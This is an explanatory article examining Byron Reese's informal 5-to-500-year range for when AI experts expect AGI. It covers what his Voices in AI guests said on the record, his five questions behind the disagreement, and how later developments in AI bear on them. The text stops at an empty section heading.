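# Byron Reese's informal tally of when AI experts expect artificial general intelligence

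## What Reese asked and what Reese reported

Byron Reese is a technology entrepreneur and writer in Austin, Texas, who hosted *Voices in AI*, an AI interview podcast, from 2017 to 2021. By his own account, he asked every guest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly an AI as versatile as a human being. In 2018 he reported several times that estimates of when AGI will arrive range from 5 to 500 years. This range is his informal summary, and there is no known table of answers, count of the people who gave dates, or median.

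### The host and the podcast

When the podcast began, Reese was chief executive and publisher of Gigaom, a technology research company. He had already founded several companies, and he wrote books on technology for general readers. In *The Fourth Age* (2018), he argued that technology had remade human life three times, first through fire and language, then farming and cities, then writing and the wheel, and that AI and robotics were bringing a fourth change. He said he wrote the book to find out why knowledgeable people kept reaching very different conclusions about AI.

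Gigaom released the first seven episodes on October 2, 2017. According to its launch announcement, *New Artificial Intelligence Podcast "Voices in AI" Now Available in iTunes* (2017), the guests included the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, Jeff Dean of Google, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Daphne Koller of the online education company Coursera and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other two, Mark Rolston and Jared Ficklin, came from argodesign, the design firm that partnered with Gigaom on the launch. Gigaom had already recorded fifty episodes by then.

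Reese nearly always talked with a single guest in each episode. Gigaom's *About Voices in AI Podcast* gives the length as an hour, but Gigaom was advertising a thirty-minute show by the time it neared its hundredth episode. The last episode listed in Metacast's *Voices in AI* is Episode 118, from January 12, 2021, while Rephonic's *Voices in AI* gives a total of 119.

"AI experts" is a loose description of the people Reese interviewed. Guests on the twenty consecutive episodes covered by the archive page headed by Voices in AI's *Episode 38* include computer science professors and research scientists, but also the head of product at the customer service company Zendesk, a vice president of Citrix, venture investors, futurists and a doctoral student. Gigaom also wanted a variety of opinion, and promised listeners everything "from beaming techno-optimism to dark dystopian despair". Choosing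 guests this way suits an interview show, but it makes extreme answers more likely than they would be in a random sample of researchers.

### Two meanings of AI and three questions about AGI

Reese often complained that people use the term "AI" for two unrelated things. In *The Case Against a General AI in 2019*, a December 2018 essay for the online series ChangeThis, he defined narrow AI as a program that can do one simple thing, such as play chess or identify spam, and AGI as a creative machine that is as versatile as a human being and can teach itself any new skill. He added that AGI would mean machines had moved from computing something to understanding it, but left open whether good answers alone would prove that a machine understands. This definition is demanding but rather vague, so two people who give different dates for AGI may have different machines in mind.

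An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. That question is easily confused with whether AGI is possible at all and whether current techniques lead to it. For example, a computer scientist might hold that the brain is a machine, so AGI must be possible, and that today's methods will never produce it, but decline to guess when somebody will find a method that does. Reese reported on all three questions between 2018 and 2020, but his accounts of what he asked vary in wording, which affects what his figures mean.

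### The statements in order of date

The earliest known statements of the range come from *AI Minute*, a daily one-minute recording that Reese made alongside the podcast. The transcripts give the day and month but not the year. The series can be dated to 2018 from Gigaom's transcript of the February 12 episode, in which Reese remembered seeing the film *War Games* when it came out in 1983 and called that "35 years ago".

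On February 23 Reese began a series of episodes on why people disagree about AGI, giving one reason in each. According to Gigaom's transcript, he opened by saying that "the range on when people think we will get" an AGI "ranges from five to five hundred years". The same sentence opens the episodes Gigaom published for February 25 and February 27. The three episodes repeat one claim from a standard introduction, so they should not count as three separate reports. Reese added, again without giving a number, that people who expect AGI sooner are generally more likely to see it as a threat to humanity.

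Counted from 2018, the range is 2023 to 2518. Reese did not date the estimates at either end, so those years are approximate.

*The Fourth Age* followed that spring. *The Case For and Against AGI*, an excerpt Gigaom published from the book, covers only whether AGI is possible. According to Gigaom's introduction, most people working in AI are convinced it is, "though they disagree about when it will happen". Neither the introduction nor the excerpt includes a number of years.

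In August 2018, Reese told the trade publication *Design News* that he asked everybody on his show whether they believed AGI was "possible, given all the techniques we now have" (Wiltz, 2018, *Who's Afraid of General AI?*). He said most answered no. By his account, they thought that "the trajectory of narrow AI is just better narrow AI" and that an AGI would require something completely different.

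That question has two parts, and a guest could say no because of either. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible would say no, and so would someone who thinks it is inevitable but needs an idea nobody has had yet. Reese's explanation suggests the second meaning, which makes this a report about method rather than timing. A guest who said no might still have expected the missing idea within ten years.

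Reese repeated the range in the ChangeThis essay, dated December 27, 2018. Estimates of when AGI might arrive "vary tremendously", he wrote, "from five to 500 years, which isn't all that helpful". He added that some people think AGI is literally impossible. The range excludes them, so 500 years is the longest estimate he reported from people who expected AGI to arrive, but not the most sceptical view he had come across.

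Reese's range was still 5 to 500 years after ten more months of interviews. Perhaps no new guest gave an estimate outside it, but it seems at least as likely that Reese was repeating a stock line without recalculating the range.

Reese's essay ends with three yes-or-no questions about whether a machine could think, understand, and have whatever spark sets living things apart. Reese wrote that the more often a reader answers yes, the more likely it is that people will build an AGI, and that most of his podcast guests "would answer all those questions with a yes". This was his guess, and he did not claim to have asked them the questions. He gave no date of his own for AGI in the essay, saying only that it would not arrive in 2019. He thought the technology "almost seems to be moving farther away" as people found out how hard it was.

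### The 95 percent

The clearest figure Reese gave for his guests is about whether artificial general intelligence is possible. In This Anthro Life's *The Fourth Age*, an anthropology podcast interview published on March 13, 2020, he said he had asked each of more than a hundred guests, "Do you believe we're going to build a general intelligence?" and that about 95 percent answered "of course". The total fits the numbering of Reese's own podcast, which had reached Episode 107 in late February.

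This is consistent with the *Design News* interview, even though most guests said no in 2018 and nearly all said yes in 2020. The 2018 question was about current techniques and the 2020 question was about whether people will ever succeed, so most guests could have given both answers without contradicting themselves. If 95 percent of a group expect AGI and more than half of the same group say current techniques will not produce it, then more than 45 percent must hold both views. This is only a rough guide, because the two reports are nineteen months apart and do not cover exactly the same guests, but it suggests that a common position on the show was confidence that AGI would come by some route nobody had yet found. Reese said much the same in 2020, when he remarked that virtually all his guests believed in AGI while nobody knew how to build it.

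For anyone who holds that position, a timeline is partly a guess about when an unknown discovery will happen, so a very wide spread of dates would not be surprising.

In the 2020 interview, Reese made only brief remarks about timing. He mentioned "experts" who say AI is 500 years away, as an example of the contradictory things people hear when one word is used for two technologies. Later, while listing his own doubts, he mocked the idea that AGI would be here in three to five years. These remarks recall both ends of the old range, but he did not state it as a range or connect it to the hundred guests.

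The 95 percent figure is probably not very exact. In the same conversation, Reese estimated that twenty institutions were working on general intelligence, "just to make up a number". He also mentioned "the five people on my show" who did not believe in AGI, one of them the investor Esther Dyson, and five doubters among about a hundred guests would give 95 percent. But in Squirro's *The Fourth Age*, an undated interview from after *Voices in AI* had ended, Reese said that 97 of 100 guests had called general intelligence possible and three had said no. More interviews cannot reduce the number of doubters from five to three, so at least one of the counts must be wrong, unless Reese had reclassified somebody. He had also changed the question from whether people are going to build an AGI to whether one is possible, which is easier to say yes to.

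Later in the Squirro interview, Reese used 97 percent again, for the share of his "AI people" who believe that they are machines. He treats the two beliefs as nearly the same, but they answer different questions. His use of one percentage for both suggests that he was recalling an impression of near-unanimity more than reporting recorded answers. That impression is probably sound, and the difference between 95 and 97 percent matters little because either figure leaves only a handful of doubters.

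Reese counted himself among that handful. In 2018 he had been more guarded, telling Wiltz that he did not disbelieve in AGI but had no evidence that it would happen. By 2020 he placed himself in the 5 percent, and he told Squirro he was "absolutely" in the no camp. Because he disagreed with the majority view he reported, it is less likely that he inflated the figure to support his own position.

### Whose estimates the range covers

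As of 2026, the December 2018 essay is the latest known statement of the full range, which does not recur in the 2020 interview or the Squirro one. In the interviews from December 2023 to January 2025 described in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of byron reese*, Reese talked mostly about *We Are Agora*, a book on the idea that humanity forms a single superorganism. According to the title of a June 2024 episode, he is 93 percent sure that nobody needs to worry about AI, but that figure is about danger, not timing.

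Reese's statements do not establish that his range of 5 to 500 years until AGI came from the more than one hundred AI experts he interviewed. In the *AI Minute* episodes he spoke of when "people" think AGI will arrive, and in the essay he wrote of "estimates" without saying whose. He first mentioned the hundred guests in 2020, when discussing whether AGI will be built. The guests are an obvious source for the range, since he had done at least fifty interviews when he first used it, and some or all of the estimates may well be theirs. But he also read widely on the subject and visited people who were building the technology, and an estimate from a book or a conference would fit his wording just as well.

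Even if every estimate did come from a guest, the range would depend on just two of them, one who said 5 years and one who said 500. The rest could have clustered around 30 years, split into an early camp and a late one, or mostly refused to name a date, and Reese's summary would be the same.

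## What individual guests said on the record

Reese was already using the 5-to-500-year range when *Voices in AI* began, months before the *AI Minute* recordings of February 2018. He quoted it to at least four guests on the seven episodes that Gigaom released on October 2, 2017, and told two of them where it came from. In *A Conversation with Oren Etzioni* (2017), he said he had heard it "in my personal conversations". In *A Conversation with Nick Bostrum* (2017), which misspells Bostrom's name, he attributed it to industry people "who have written some code or something".

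These remarks make it more likely that the estimates came from people Reese had spoken to, and that at least some of them had technical experience. But Reese was quoting the range by about the spring of 2017, too early for it to summarize the views of his hundred-odd guests. That date comes from *A Conversation with Jeff Dean* (2017), in which Dean said Google had released TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, about a year and a half earlier. TensorFlow was released in November 2015.

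### The guests Reese asked for a date

In *A conversation with Yoshua Bengio* (2017), the first episode, Reese began by asking whether people would eventually build an AGI at least as versatile as a human. "Certainly," said Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal. Reese then told him the range of predictions, asked why people disagreed so much, and invited him to make his own. Bengio declined, saying that he had no crystal ball and that Reese "shouldn't be asking those questions".

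Bengio explained his refusal by comparing AI research to climbing a mountain that looks like the highest one around, when you can't see whether a higher one stands behind it. He said researchers had come a long way in perception but were still taking baby steps in higher-level thinking. If existing concepts were enough, AGI might come in perhaps ten years, given enough computing power. If not, some obstacle nobody could foresee might hold researchers up for a hundred years.

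Bengio used the figures of 10 and 100 years to show why a number would not be informative, not as an estimated range, and he did not say how likely either was. He was more definite that computers lacked common sense. He said many researchers in his area thought the remedy would include better unsupervised learning, in which a computer learns from observation without anyone telling it the right answers. His example was a two-year-old who knows that a dropped ball will fall, though nobody has taught her any physics.

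Reese said to Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, "I assume you think that we'll eventually build a general intelligence." Etzioni agreed because, as a materialist, he thought that people are made of atoms and molecules and that nothing about intelligence is out of reach for a machine. He added that building one would "easily take more than twenty-five years" and could take as long as a thousand.

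Reese quoted the range only after that, and asked Etzioni where in it he would cast his ballot. Etzioni offered thousand-to-one odds that AGI would not arrive within five years. Taken literally, those odds put the chance at about 0.1 percent, and he would have won the bet, since nobody had built an AGI by October 2022. He was also "very comfortable" ruling out the next twenty-five years, until 2042. Beyond that, he set only a very distant outer limit and would not choose between fifty years, a hundred years or more.

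Etzioni thought AGI would take several breakthroughs that were hard even to imagine in 2017. One example was a way for a machine to store the meaning of text, images and video, much as a listener remembers the gist of a podcast. He said no existing method could do this. He also said that even with a computer of unlimited speed and memory, neither he nor anyone else could build a human-level AI. If that was right, faster hardware alone would not bring AGI any closer.

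Etzioni's institute had a program, Aristo, that answered school science questions. It scored about 60 percent on fourth-grade questions overall and close to 80 percent on multiple-choice questions without diagrams. A slight change in the wording of a question could make it fail. Etzioni did not believe that scaling Aristo up to twelfth-grade science and beyond would eventually produce an AGI.

### Guests who talked about timing anyway

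Reese gave Jeff Dean, who led the Google Brain research project, the range of predictions and asked why there was "such a disparity in what people think". Dean answered that nobody quite knew how humans process information and form strategies, so nobody knew how much work remained. Without being asked for a date, he added that systems with "pretty broad kinds of intelligence" would exist "maybe in the next twenty or thirty years", with "high error bars".

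Dean gave the closest thing to a point estimate in these interviews, but it may not be an estimate for AGI. When Reese asked whether he expected to see an AGI while still in his prime, Dean joked that he could have a bike accident tomorrow. He then predicted that in fifteen or twenty years there would be impressive things that were hard to imagine in 2017, but he didn't say that AGI would be one of them. Later he called AGI "a pretty long-term goal". His own target was a system that had learned a hundred thousand tasks and could quickly learn the next one without help from a human expert. When Reese suggested that this might be an AGI, Dean said only that it would start to look more like a system that could improve itself.

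Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, gave no year of his own. Reese quoted the range and asked where people who dismiss the subject go wrong. Bostrom replied that anyone who saw basically no chance of AGI in the next several hundred years was overconfident, because people have a poor record of predicting technology over centuries. He cited a survey of machine learning experts in which the median year for a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040 or 2050, depending on the group. That median should not be counted as Bostrom's forecast. Speaking for himself, he said that superintelligence might come "perhaps within the lifetime of people alive today".

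Reese used looser wording with Jared Ficklin, a designer and partner at argodesign. In *A Conversation with Jared Ficklin* (2017), he asked why some people expected AGI in a few years ("five years is the earliest") and worried about it, while others thought it was hundreds of years off and did not worry. Ficklin described a danger for each timescale. He thought the five-year danger was that people would hand control to AI that was still at the level of a toddler, with results such as a power grid failure. The hundred-year danger was the Hollywood one, in which machines turn on humanity. He gave no date for AGI, and his five years referred to a risk from machines that were not very intelligent.

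Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and then chief scientist of OpenAI, brought up timing before Reese did. At the start of *A Conversation with Ilya Sutskever*, published on April 18, 2019, Reese asked him to describe OpenAI and its mission. Sutskever said OpenAI took the long-term view that computers would eventually match or exceed humans in every way. "We don't know when it's going to happen," he said, and then spoke of "tens of years, it's unknown". This was a passing remark, and taking "tens of years" to mean twenty or thirty would read too much into it.

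| Guest | Episode and release | What Reese asked | Answer on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 1, October 2017 | For a prediction, after giving the range | Declined |
| Oren Etzioni | 2, October 2017 | For a place in the range | More than 25 years, possibly a thousand, after several breakthroughs |
| Jeff Dean | 4, October 2017 | Why estimates differ so much | "Maybe" 20 or 30 years, for "pretty broad" intelligence |
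| Nick Bostrom | 6, October 2017 | Where people who dismiss the subject go wrong | No year of his own; cited a survey median of 2040 or 2050 |
| Jared Ficklin | 7, October 2017 | Why some people say five years and others hundreds | No date |
| Ilya Sutskever | 85, April 2019 | To describe OpenAI's mission | "Tens of years, it's unknown" |

### Whether the range steered the answers

Reese changed his wording from guest to guest, so even a complete list of the answers would not be replies to the same question. He also tended to mention the range before guests had said anything about timing, which could have steered them towards some point inside it or towards responding to one of its ends.

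Etzioni spoke about timing both before and after Reese told him the range, so his interview offers a rough check on whether hearing it affected what he said. Beforehand, he mentioned a thousand years, which is well outside the range. Afterwards, he talked about five years, the low number Reese had just given him, and no longer mentioned a thousand. His view had not obviously changed, but the range did seem to influence which part of his view he talked about.

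Dean's case is harder to judge. After hearing the range, he said that some people thought AGI was right around the corner, others thought it nearly impossible, and he was "somewhere in the middle". He may have been placing himself between Reese's extremes, but he did not just choose the midpoint, since his estimate of twenty or thirty years is far closer to five than to 500.

### Looking for the two ends

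None of these answers puts AGI anywhere near five years away. Etzioni said he knew of nobody in the field who thought it could happen that soon, though some "so-called futurists" might. This seems to conflict with Reese's remark to Bostrom that the range came from people in the industry who had written code. They could both be right, since plenty of people have written code without doing AI research. Whoever gave Reese the five-year figure remains unidentified.

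The source of the 500 is also unknown. Bengio gave a hundred years as a scenario. Etzioni was the only guest here to estimate a longer period himself, and his thousand years is double Reese's upper limit. Etzioni meant it as the longest AGI could take, so Reese might reasonably have left it out of a range of best guesses. But Reese quoted "five to five hundred years" to Etzioni moments after hearing the larger number, and he was still using 500 more than a year later, which strengthens the suspicion that the range was a stock line.

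### Whether current methods lead to AGI

Reese told *Design News* in 2018 that most of his guests did not think AGI was possible with current techniques. Of the five guests who addressed the question in these transcripts, only Etzioni gave something close to a plain no.

Bengio said that nobody knew whether the existing tools would be enough. Bostrom said "the jury's still out". He thought faster computers, more data and better algorithms would together be enough, but it was unclear how much better the algorithms had to be. He also thought researchers might already be on the right path. Dean expected some of the work under way in 2017 to be part of the solution, but saw "a huge set of things that we don't know how to solve yet".

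Sutskever was the most confident in existing methods. When Reese asked whether general intelligence might have nothing to do with neural networks and machine learning, Sutskever called that highly unlikely. He expected deep networks and backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting a network to reduce its errors, to remain in use all the way to general intelligence, but he also said that "important missing pieces exist".

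How many of these answers count as a no depends on the question. Sutskever, Dean and Etzioni all thought something was missing, so all three would say no if asked whether existing techniques are enough by themselves. If asked whether AGI will grow out of existing techniques, Sutskever would say yes and Dean would say partly. Reese's summary for *Design News* made it sound as if his guests expected AGI to need something completely different, which fits Etzioni much better than the others. But these are five prominent guests out of more than a hundred, and the rest may have been closer to Etzioni.

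### Esther Dyson

All five of those guests expected AGI or something close to it, in line with the 95 percent Reese later reported. The one doubter he named in 2020 was the investor Esther Dyson, the guest on Episode 8. The summary that Voices in AI published with the transcript of her interview lists intelligence, jobs and her experience as a backup cosmonaut among the subjects. It does not mention AGI, so it neither supports nor contradicts what Reese said about her.

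Reese's description of Dyson as a disbeliever is best treated as his recollection, not a quotation. If he remembered correctly, she is one of the people the range leaves out.

### What Sutskever and Dean said later

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever predicted AI that learns like humans and becomes superhuman in "five to twenty" years, according to *Sutskever Refuses to Answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. That would be between 2030 and 2045. This range is more specific than "tens of years", but his 2019 remark was so vague that it is hard to say how much his expectations had changed.

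In 2025, Dean also predicted that AI systems would work at the level of junior engineers within a year, according to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*. This bolder forecast covers one kind of work and does not replace his earlier estimate of twenty or thirty years for broad intelligence.

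## How Reese explained the disagreement

Reese asked several guests why AGI timelines differ so much, and by 2018 he had his own answer. He told Wiltz that knowledgeable people reach different conclusions about AI because they "believe different things", not because they know different things. He had come to see the question as more philosophical than technical.

Reese explained the disagreement in two ways. He listed five questions on which, he said, people who expect AGI soon disagree with people who think it is far off. He also thought the whole debate rested on a single question, whether people are machines. The list explains the range of predicted dates much better.

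### The five questions

Reese addressed one question a day in the *AI Minute* episodes that Gigaom released from February 23 to 27, 2018. That November he covered all five again in *Friend or foe* (2018), an article for the London School of Economics blog LSE Business Review.

Reese began with the disagreement over how far away an unsupervised learner is, meaning a system that could make sense of data from the internet without human labelling or teaching, and so learn faster than people could teach it. In 2018, he wrote, teaching a program to recognise cats took a large set of photos that people had labelled as cat or not cat, and teaching it to recognise dogs meant starting again. According to Gigaom's transcript, he said people who expect AGI soon think an unsupervised learner may be quite close, while the others think it is much further off, if it is possible at all.

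Reese next described a disagreement over how fast an AGI would improve. According to him, many people who worry about AGI expect it to improve itself repeatedly, getting smarter by the day, then by the hour, then by the minute, until it is as far ahead of humans as humans are of ants. Their opponents call this a tired science fiction trope. They accept that an AGI might improve itself in some narrow domains, but think anyone who expects it to become all-knowing has misunderstood what intelligence is.

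People also disagree about how complicated intelligence is. Those who expect AGI soon tend to think that a few laws might govern it, much as Newton's three laws govern motion, in which case one breakthrough could be enough. Others see the brain as a collection of evolutionary hacks that researchers will have to work out one at a time. Reese pointed out in the February 25 episode of Gigaom's *AI Minute* that both sides appeal to biology. The first group observes that the human genetic code is quite small and differs very little from a chimpanzee's, so intelligence might need only a little code. The second group points to the brain's many parts, which do different jobs.

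The genetic argument is suggestive but leaves a lot out. A genome contains instructions for growing a brain, which then learns for years. A short set of instructions might well be enough to build an AGI, but the system would still need something to learn from.

Reese's fourth question was how special human abilities are. In the February 26 episode of Gigaom's *AI Minute*, he phrased it as whether people are "down on humanity". Those who expect AGI soon don't find creativity especially mysterious and see people as fairly straightforward computing devices. Those who think it is far off believe nobody understands how intuition, emotion and consciousness work in humans, let alone how to build a machine that has them.

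Finally, Reese asked whether narrow AI is a step towards AGI. Engineers might gradually improve today's programs until they have a general intelligence. Or AGI might be an entirely different technology and, as he put it in the episode Gigaom published on February 27, nobody has even started thinking about how to build it.

### Whether people are machines

In his December 2018 essay, Reese wrote that everyone who thinks AGI is possible shares one core assumption, that the brain is a machine and so the mind must be one too. On this view, if everything in the universe obeys the laws of physics, then so does whatever makes people intelligent, and people can eventually build something that does the same. He asked readers to imagine an artificial neuron that works exactly like a natural one, and then a copy of a person's brain that is accurate down to the atom. It is hard to say why the copy would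 lack that person's intelligence.

Reese presented the case against AGI as the argument that computers only manipulate symbols, which mean nothing to them. One of his examples was ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 to imitate a psychologist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum turned against the program when he saw people confiding in it. He thought it was a lie for a computer to print "I understand", since there was no "I" and no understanding.

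Reese's main example was the Chinese room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In Reese's version, a librarian who knows no Chinese sits in a sealed room full of books. Someone slides a question in Chinese under the door. The librarian looks up the first symbol in one book, which points to another book for the next symbol, and so on until the last book shows which symbols to copy as a reply. The reply is witty and profound, but the librarian doesn't know what it means. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position and so understands nothing.

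One response is that the whole room understands Chinese, even though the librarian does not. Reese thought this response was weak, because the librarian could memorise every book and still not know whether the answer was about "dishwater or doorbells". He discussed at greater length what he called the "quacks like a duck" reply, which he traced to Alan Turing: if the room gives good answers to questions in Chinese, it understands Chinese, and there is nothing more to ask.

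The essay ends with three yes-or-no questions: whether the Chinese room thinks, whether the room or the librarian understands Chinese, and whether a machine could get "the juice." The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses that term for whatever makes a trapped animal desperate to escape, while a trapped robot just works through a series of steps. Reese tells readers who don't believe in the juice to answer yes to the third question.

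These questions have a serious flaw as a test of whether AGI will be built. Someone could answer no to the first two and still expect machines to do everything a person can do, but without understanding any of it. Whether that would count as AGI depends on whether understanding is part of the definition, which Reese never quite settled. Searle himself does not fit the division. He thought brains are machines that think, but denied that running a program is enough to produce understanding. The linguist Bender (2026) raised a related objection in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. An atom-by-atom copy of a brain might be intelligent without showing that a digital computer could be.

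Still, Reese had noticed that his guests differed from other people on whether people are machines. He told This Anthro Life that guests answered the question with an almost scornful "of course". General audiences mostly disagreed. His interviewer put the share who agreed at only 15 percent, and Reese did not correct him. When Reese's editor read the idea in the manuscript of *The Fourth Age*, he asked in the margin whether anybody really believed it. According to Reese, Esther Dyson rejected AGI because machines do not have souls.

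### Reese's own doubts

Reese thought people might be machines, but he saw no reason to believe that they are. He gave three reasons for doubting that anyone would build an AGI: nobody understands how the brain works, how it gives rise to a mind with emotions, or how people come to be conscious. He said that a computer can measure temperature, but a person feels warmth.

Reese's favourite evidence was the nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons. Volunteers in the OpenWorm project were trying to reproduce its behaviour in a computer by modelling those neurons. In the July 6 episode of Gigaom's *AI Minute*, Reese said they had been trying for twenty years without success and admitted that it might not be possible. OpenWorm began in 2011, though scientists had sequenced the worm's genome in 1998. Reese reasoned that if researchers could not explain 302 neurons, the human brain was hard to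 understand for reasons beyond its having a hundred billion of them.

This is good evidence that copying a brain is hard, but much weaker evidence that building an AGI is hard, because an AGI does not have to be a copy. Reese himself gave the best reason for thinking so when he said in 2020 that almost nothing researchers had learned about human reasoning had been useful in machine learning. If machine learning had come that far without an understanding of the brain, it might be able to keep advancing without one.

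In the May 17 episode of Gigaom's *AI Minute*, Reese said nobody knows whether an AGI would have to be conscious, and that until somebody does, people can't say much about when it will arrive. He could have made this a sixth question, since two people who agree about everything else might give very different dates if only one thinks engineers must first work out how to build a conscious machine.

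Reese was most specific about what he called transfer learning, the human ability to apply experience from one situation to another. He asked Wiltz to imagine a trout in a river and an identical one in a bottle of formaldehyde. Anyone can say at once that the two weigh the same but differ in temperature and probably in colour, without having seen such a pair. Reese did not believe machine learning could produce this ability, because there were too many combinations to learn. He thought that if AGI was possible at all, it would have to evolve, because people could not engineer it.

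### Why the five questions explain more

Disagreement over whether people are machines can't explain much of the 5-to-500-year range. It separates people who think AGI is possible from people who think it is impossible, and the second group gives no dates. About 95 percent of Reese's guests thought people would build an AGI, so nearly all of them were in the first group.

Materialists don't necessarily expect AGI soon. Oren Etzioni, a materialist, thought it might take a thousand years. Brooks thinks something very big is missing from our understanding of living things, but by Reese's own account he is convinced that it is purely mechanical.

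The five questions explain the disagreement better because people who share Etzioni's materialism can disagree about all of them. A materialist who thinks that intelligence is simple, that machines will soon learn by themselves and that current methods are on the right path has good reason to give an early date, while one who thinks the brain relies on a thousand separate tricks has good reason to give a late one.

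The list has weaknesses. Asking whether AGI is already on the way is close to asking whether it will arrive soon, so a person's answer may restate their timeline without explaining it. The questions also overlap. Reese's example of someone who thinks intelligence is simple was Pedro Domingos, whose book *The Master Algorithm* argues that a single algorithm could learn everything from data, which is also a belief about unsupervised learning. How fast an AGI would improve matters mostly after it arrives, and affects the date only if AI speeds up research before then. Reese never published a comparison of his guests' dates with their answers to the five questions, so the pattern is his impression from many conversations.

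The impression is probably fair, but it fits poorly with the last line of Reese's essay, where he concluded that people disagree less about technology than about reality. Most of the five questions are about technology, and people can change their minds about them when somebody builds something.

### Whether people who expect AGI soon fear it

Reese's claim that people who expect AGI sooner are generally more worried about it also appears throughout the November article. He described one side of the debate interchangeably as people who think AGI is coming soon, who believe it is a "looming threat" and who are "troubled" by it.

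The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the obvious counterexample, because he was hopeful and expected human-level AI soon. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, only eleven years after Reese's episodes. He discussed the dangers, but he looked forward to a future in which people merge with their machines and overcome disease and death. The religion scholars Geraci and Robinson write that popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic texts, with computers bringing about the glorious new world.

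One optimist does not refute a claim about what is generally true, and Reese knew such people existed. In 2020 he described people who expect to build an AGI on Monday and ask it to cure every disease on Tuesday. But this optimist's example does suggest that a short timeline raises both the possible benefits and the possible harms. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) noticed something similar in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, where they write that many AI chief executives predict a century of progress in the next few years. Some of the industry's strongest critics also believe that superintelligence will transform society by itself, and want to slow AI down for that reason.

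The same person can also be hopeful and afraid. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote the essay that Kapoor and colleagues cite for the idea of a compressed century. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

The other half of Reese's claim seems better supported. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to worry about it now, and the article lists Etzioni among those who find the fears far-fetched.

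Reese went too far when he told Wiltz that nobody who says AI will take over the world works in the field. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, had been warning about loss of control for years. In the June 9 episode of Gigaom's *AI Minute*, Reese said people should be cautious about claims that superintelligence will end humanity, partly because every earlier prediction of the end of the world had been wrong. That argument was not much better, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it.

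### What has happened to the five questions

Events since 2018 have largely settled the question about unsupervised learning and disproved the strongest form of the claim that narrow AI and AGI are unrelated. People still disagree about the rest.

OpenAI introduced its first GPT language model in June 2018, about four months after Reese asked about unsupervised learners in his episode. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text, which requires no labelling because the text already contains the answers. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls this stage pretraining in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve science problems, write code and be helpful assistants. Developers therefore still do a good deal of teaching, rather than plugging a model into the internet and leaving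 it alone. But people who thought machines would soon learn from huge amounts of unlabelled data were right.

This has also undercut Reese's doubts about transfer. Current chatbots can easily answer his questions about the two trout, and the question he used to try on every chatbot, whether a nickel or the sun is bigger. In 2018 none he had tried got it right, and by March 2020 he said only that none had "up until recently". A child still needs far fewer examples than a model does, but Reese had claimed that machine learning could not produce the ability at all.

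In 2018 Reese described people who thought narrow AI and AGI had nothing in common but their names. General-purpose models later came out of machine learning, which also produced spam filters and cat detectors. People still disagree about whether these models are already AGI or will lead to it. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas said he had not expected next-token prediction to "solve general intelligence". He now thinks it has, and finds it extremely confusing that many AI researchers still deny it.

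If he is right, people who thought intelligence was simple have a strong case, because predicting the next piece of text is a simple goal. But a simple training method can produce a complicated model. A trained model contains billions of numbers that nobody set by hand, and these could encode something like the countless separate tricks the other side expected. Researchers can now build the machine without first working out each trick, but this doesn't show that intelligence follows a few laws.

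Human abilities look less special than they did, at least those that people can judge by results. In 2020 Reese already thought that one move by AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, "had to be" creative, but he doubted that an AI could write *Harry Potter*. Models now write both code and stories, though how good the stories are is a matter of taste. This doesn't settle whether a machine can feel anything, and people who think AGI requires consciousness can still argue that no one has made progress on the hardest part.

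The speed of AI improvement can now be measured, at least in part. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the argument for rapid self-improvement, in which AI that can automate AI research would build better AI, which would build better AI still. Sceptics reply that new computer chips take time to make, though better software might produce large gains on existing chips.

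In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It estimated that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude studied how staff and AI carried them out. A separate Claude model then rated how automated each kind of work was. More than 90 percent of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it with full autonomy.

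A company's own model is not an ideal judge of that company's automation, but outside researchers also found that the pace had increased. Chan and Huamani reported that the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even if the estimate is right, doubling the pace in a year is far from an AI that gets smarter by the minute. But it would mean that AI is speeding up its own development while people still argue over whether AGI has arrived, so this question now affects timelines as well as fears.

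How far the process will go depends partly on work that is harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the prospect of self-improving AI seriously. But they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These were first results, and the group plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

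## What the spread can show beside surveys and scored forecasts

Reese's range is evidence that some people disagree enormously about when AGI will arrive, but we can't tell from it what most of them think or how sure they are. Formal surveys of AI experts are better evidence on both points, although the answers also vary widely, and small changes in how a question is worded can shift the results by decades.

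### What a range leaves out

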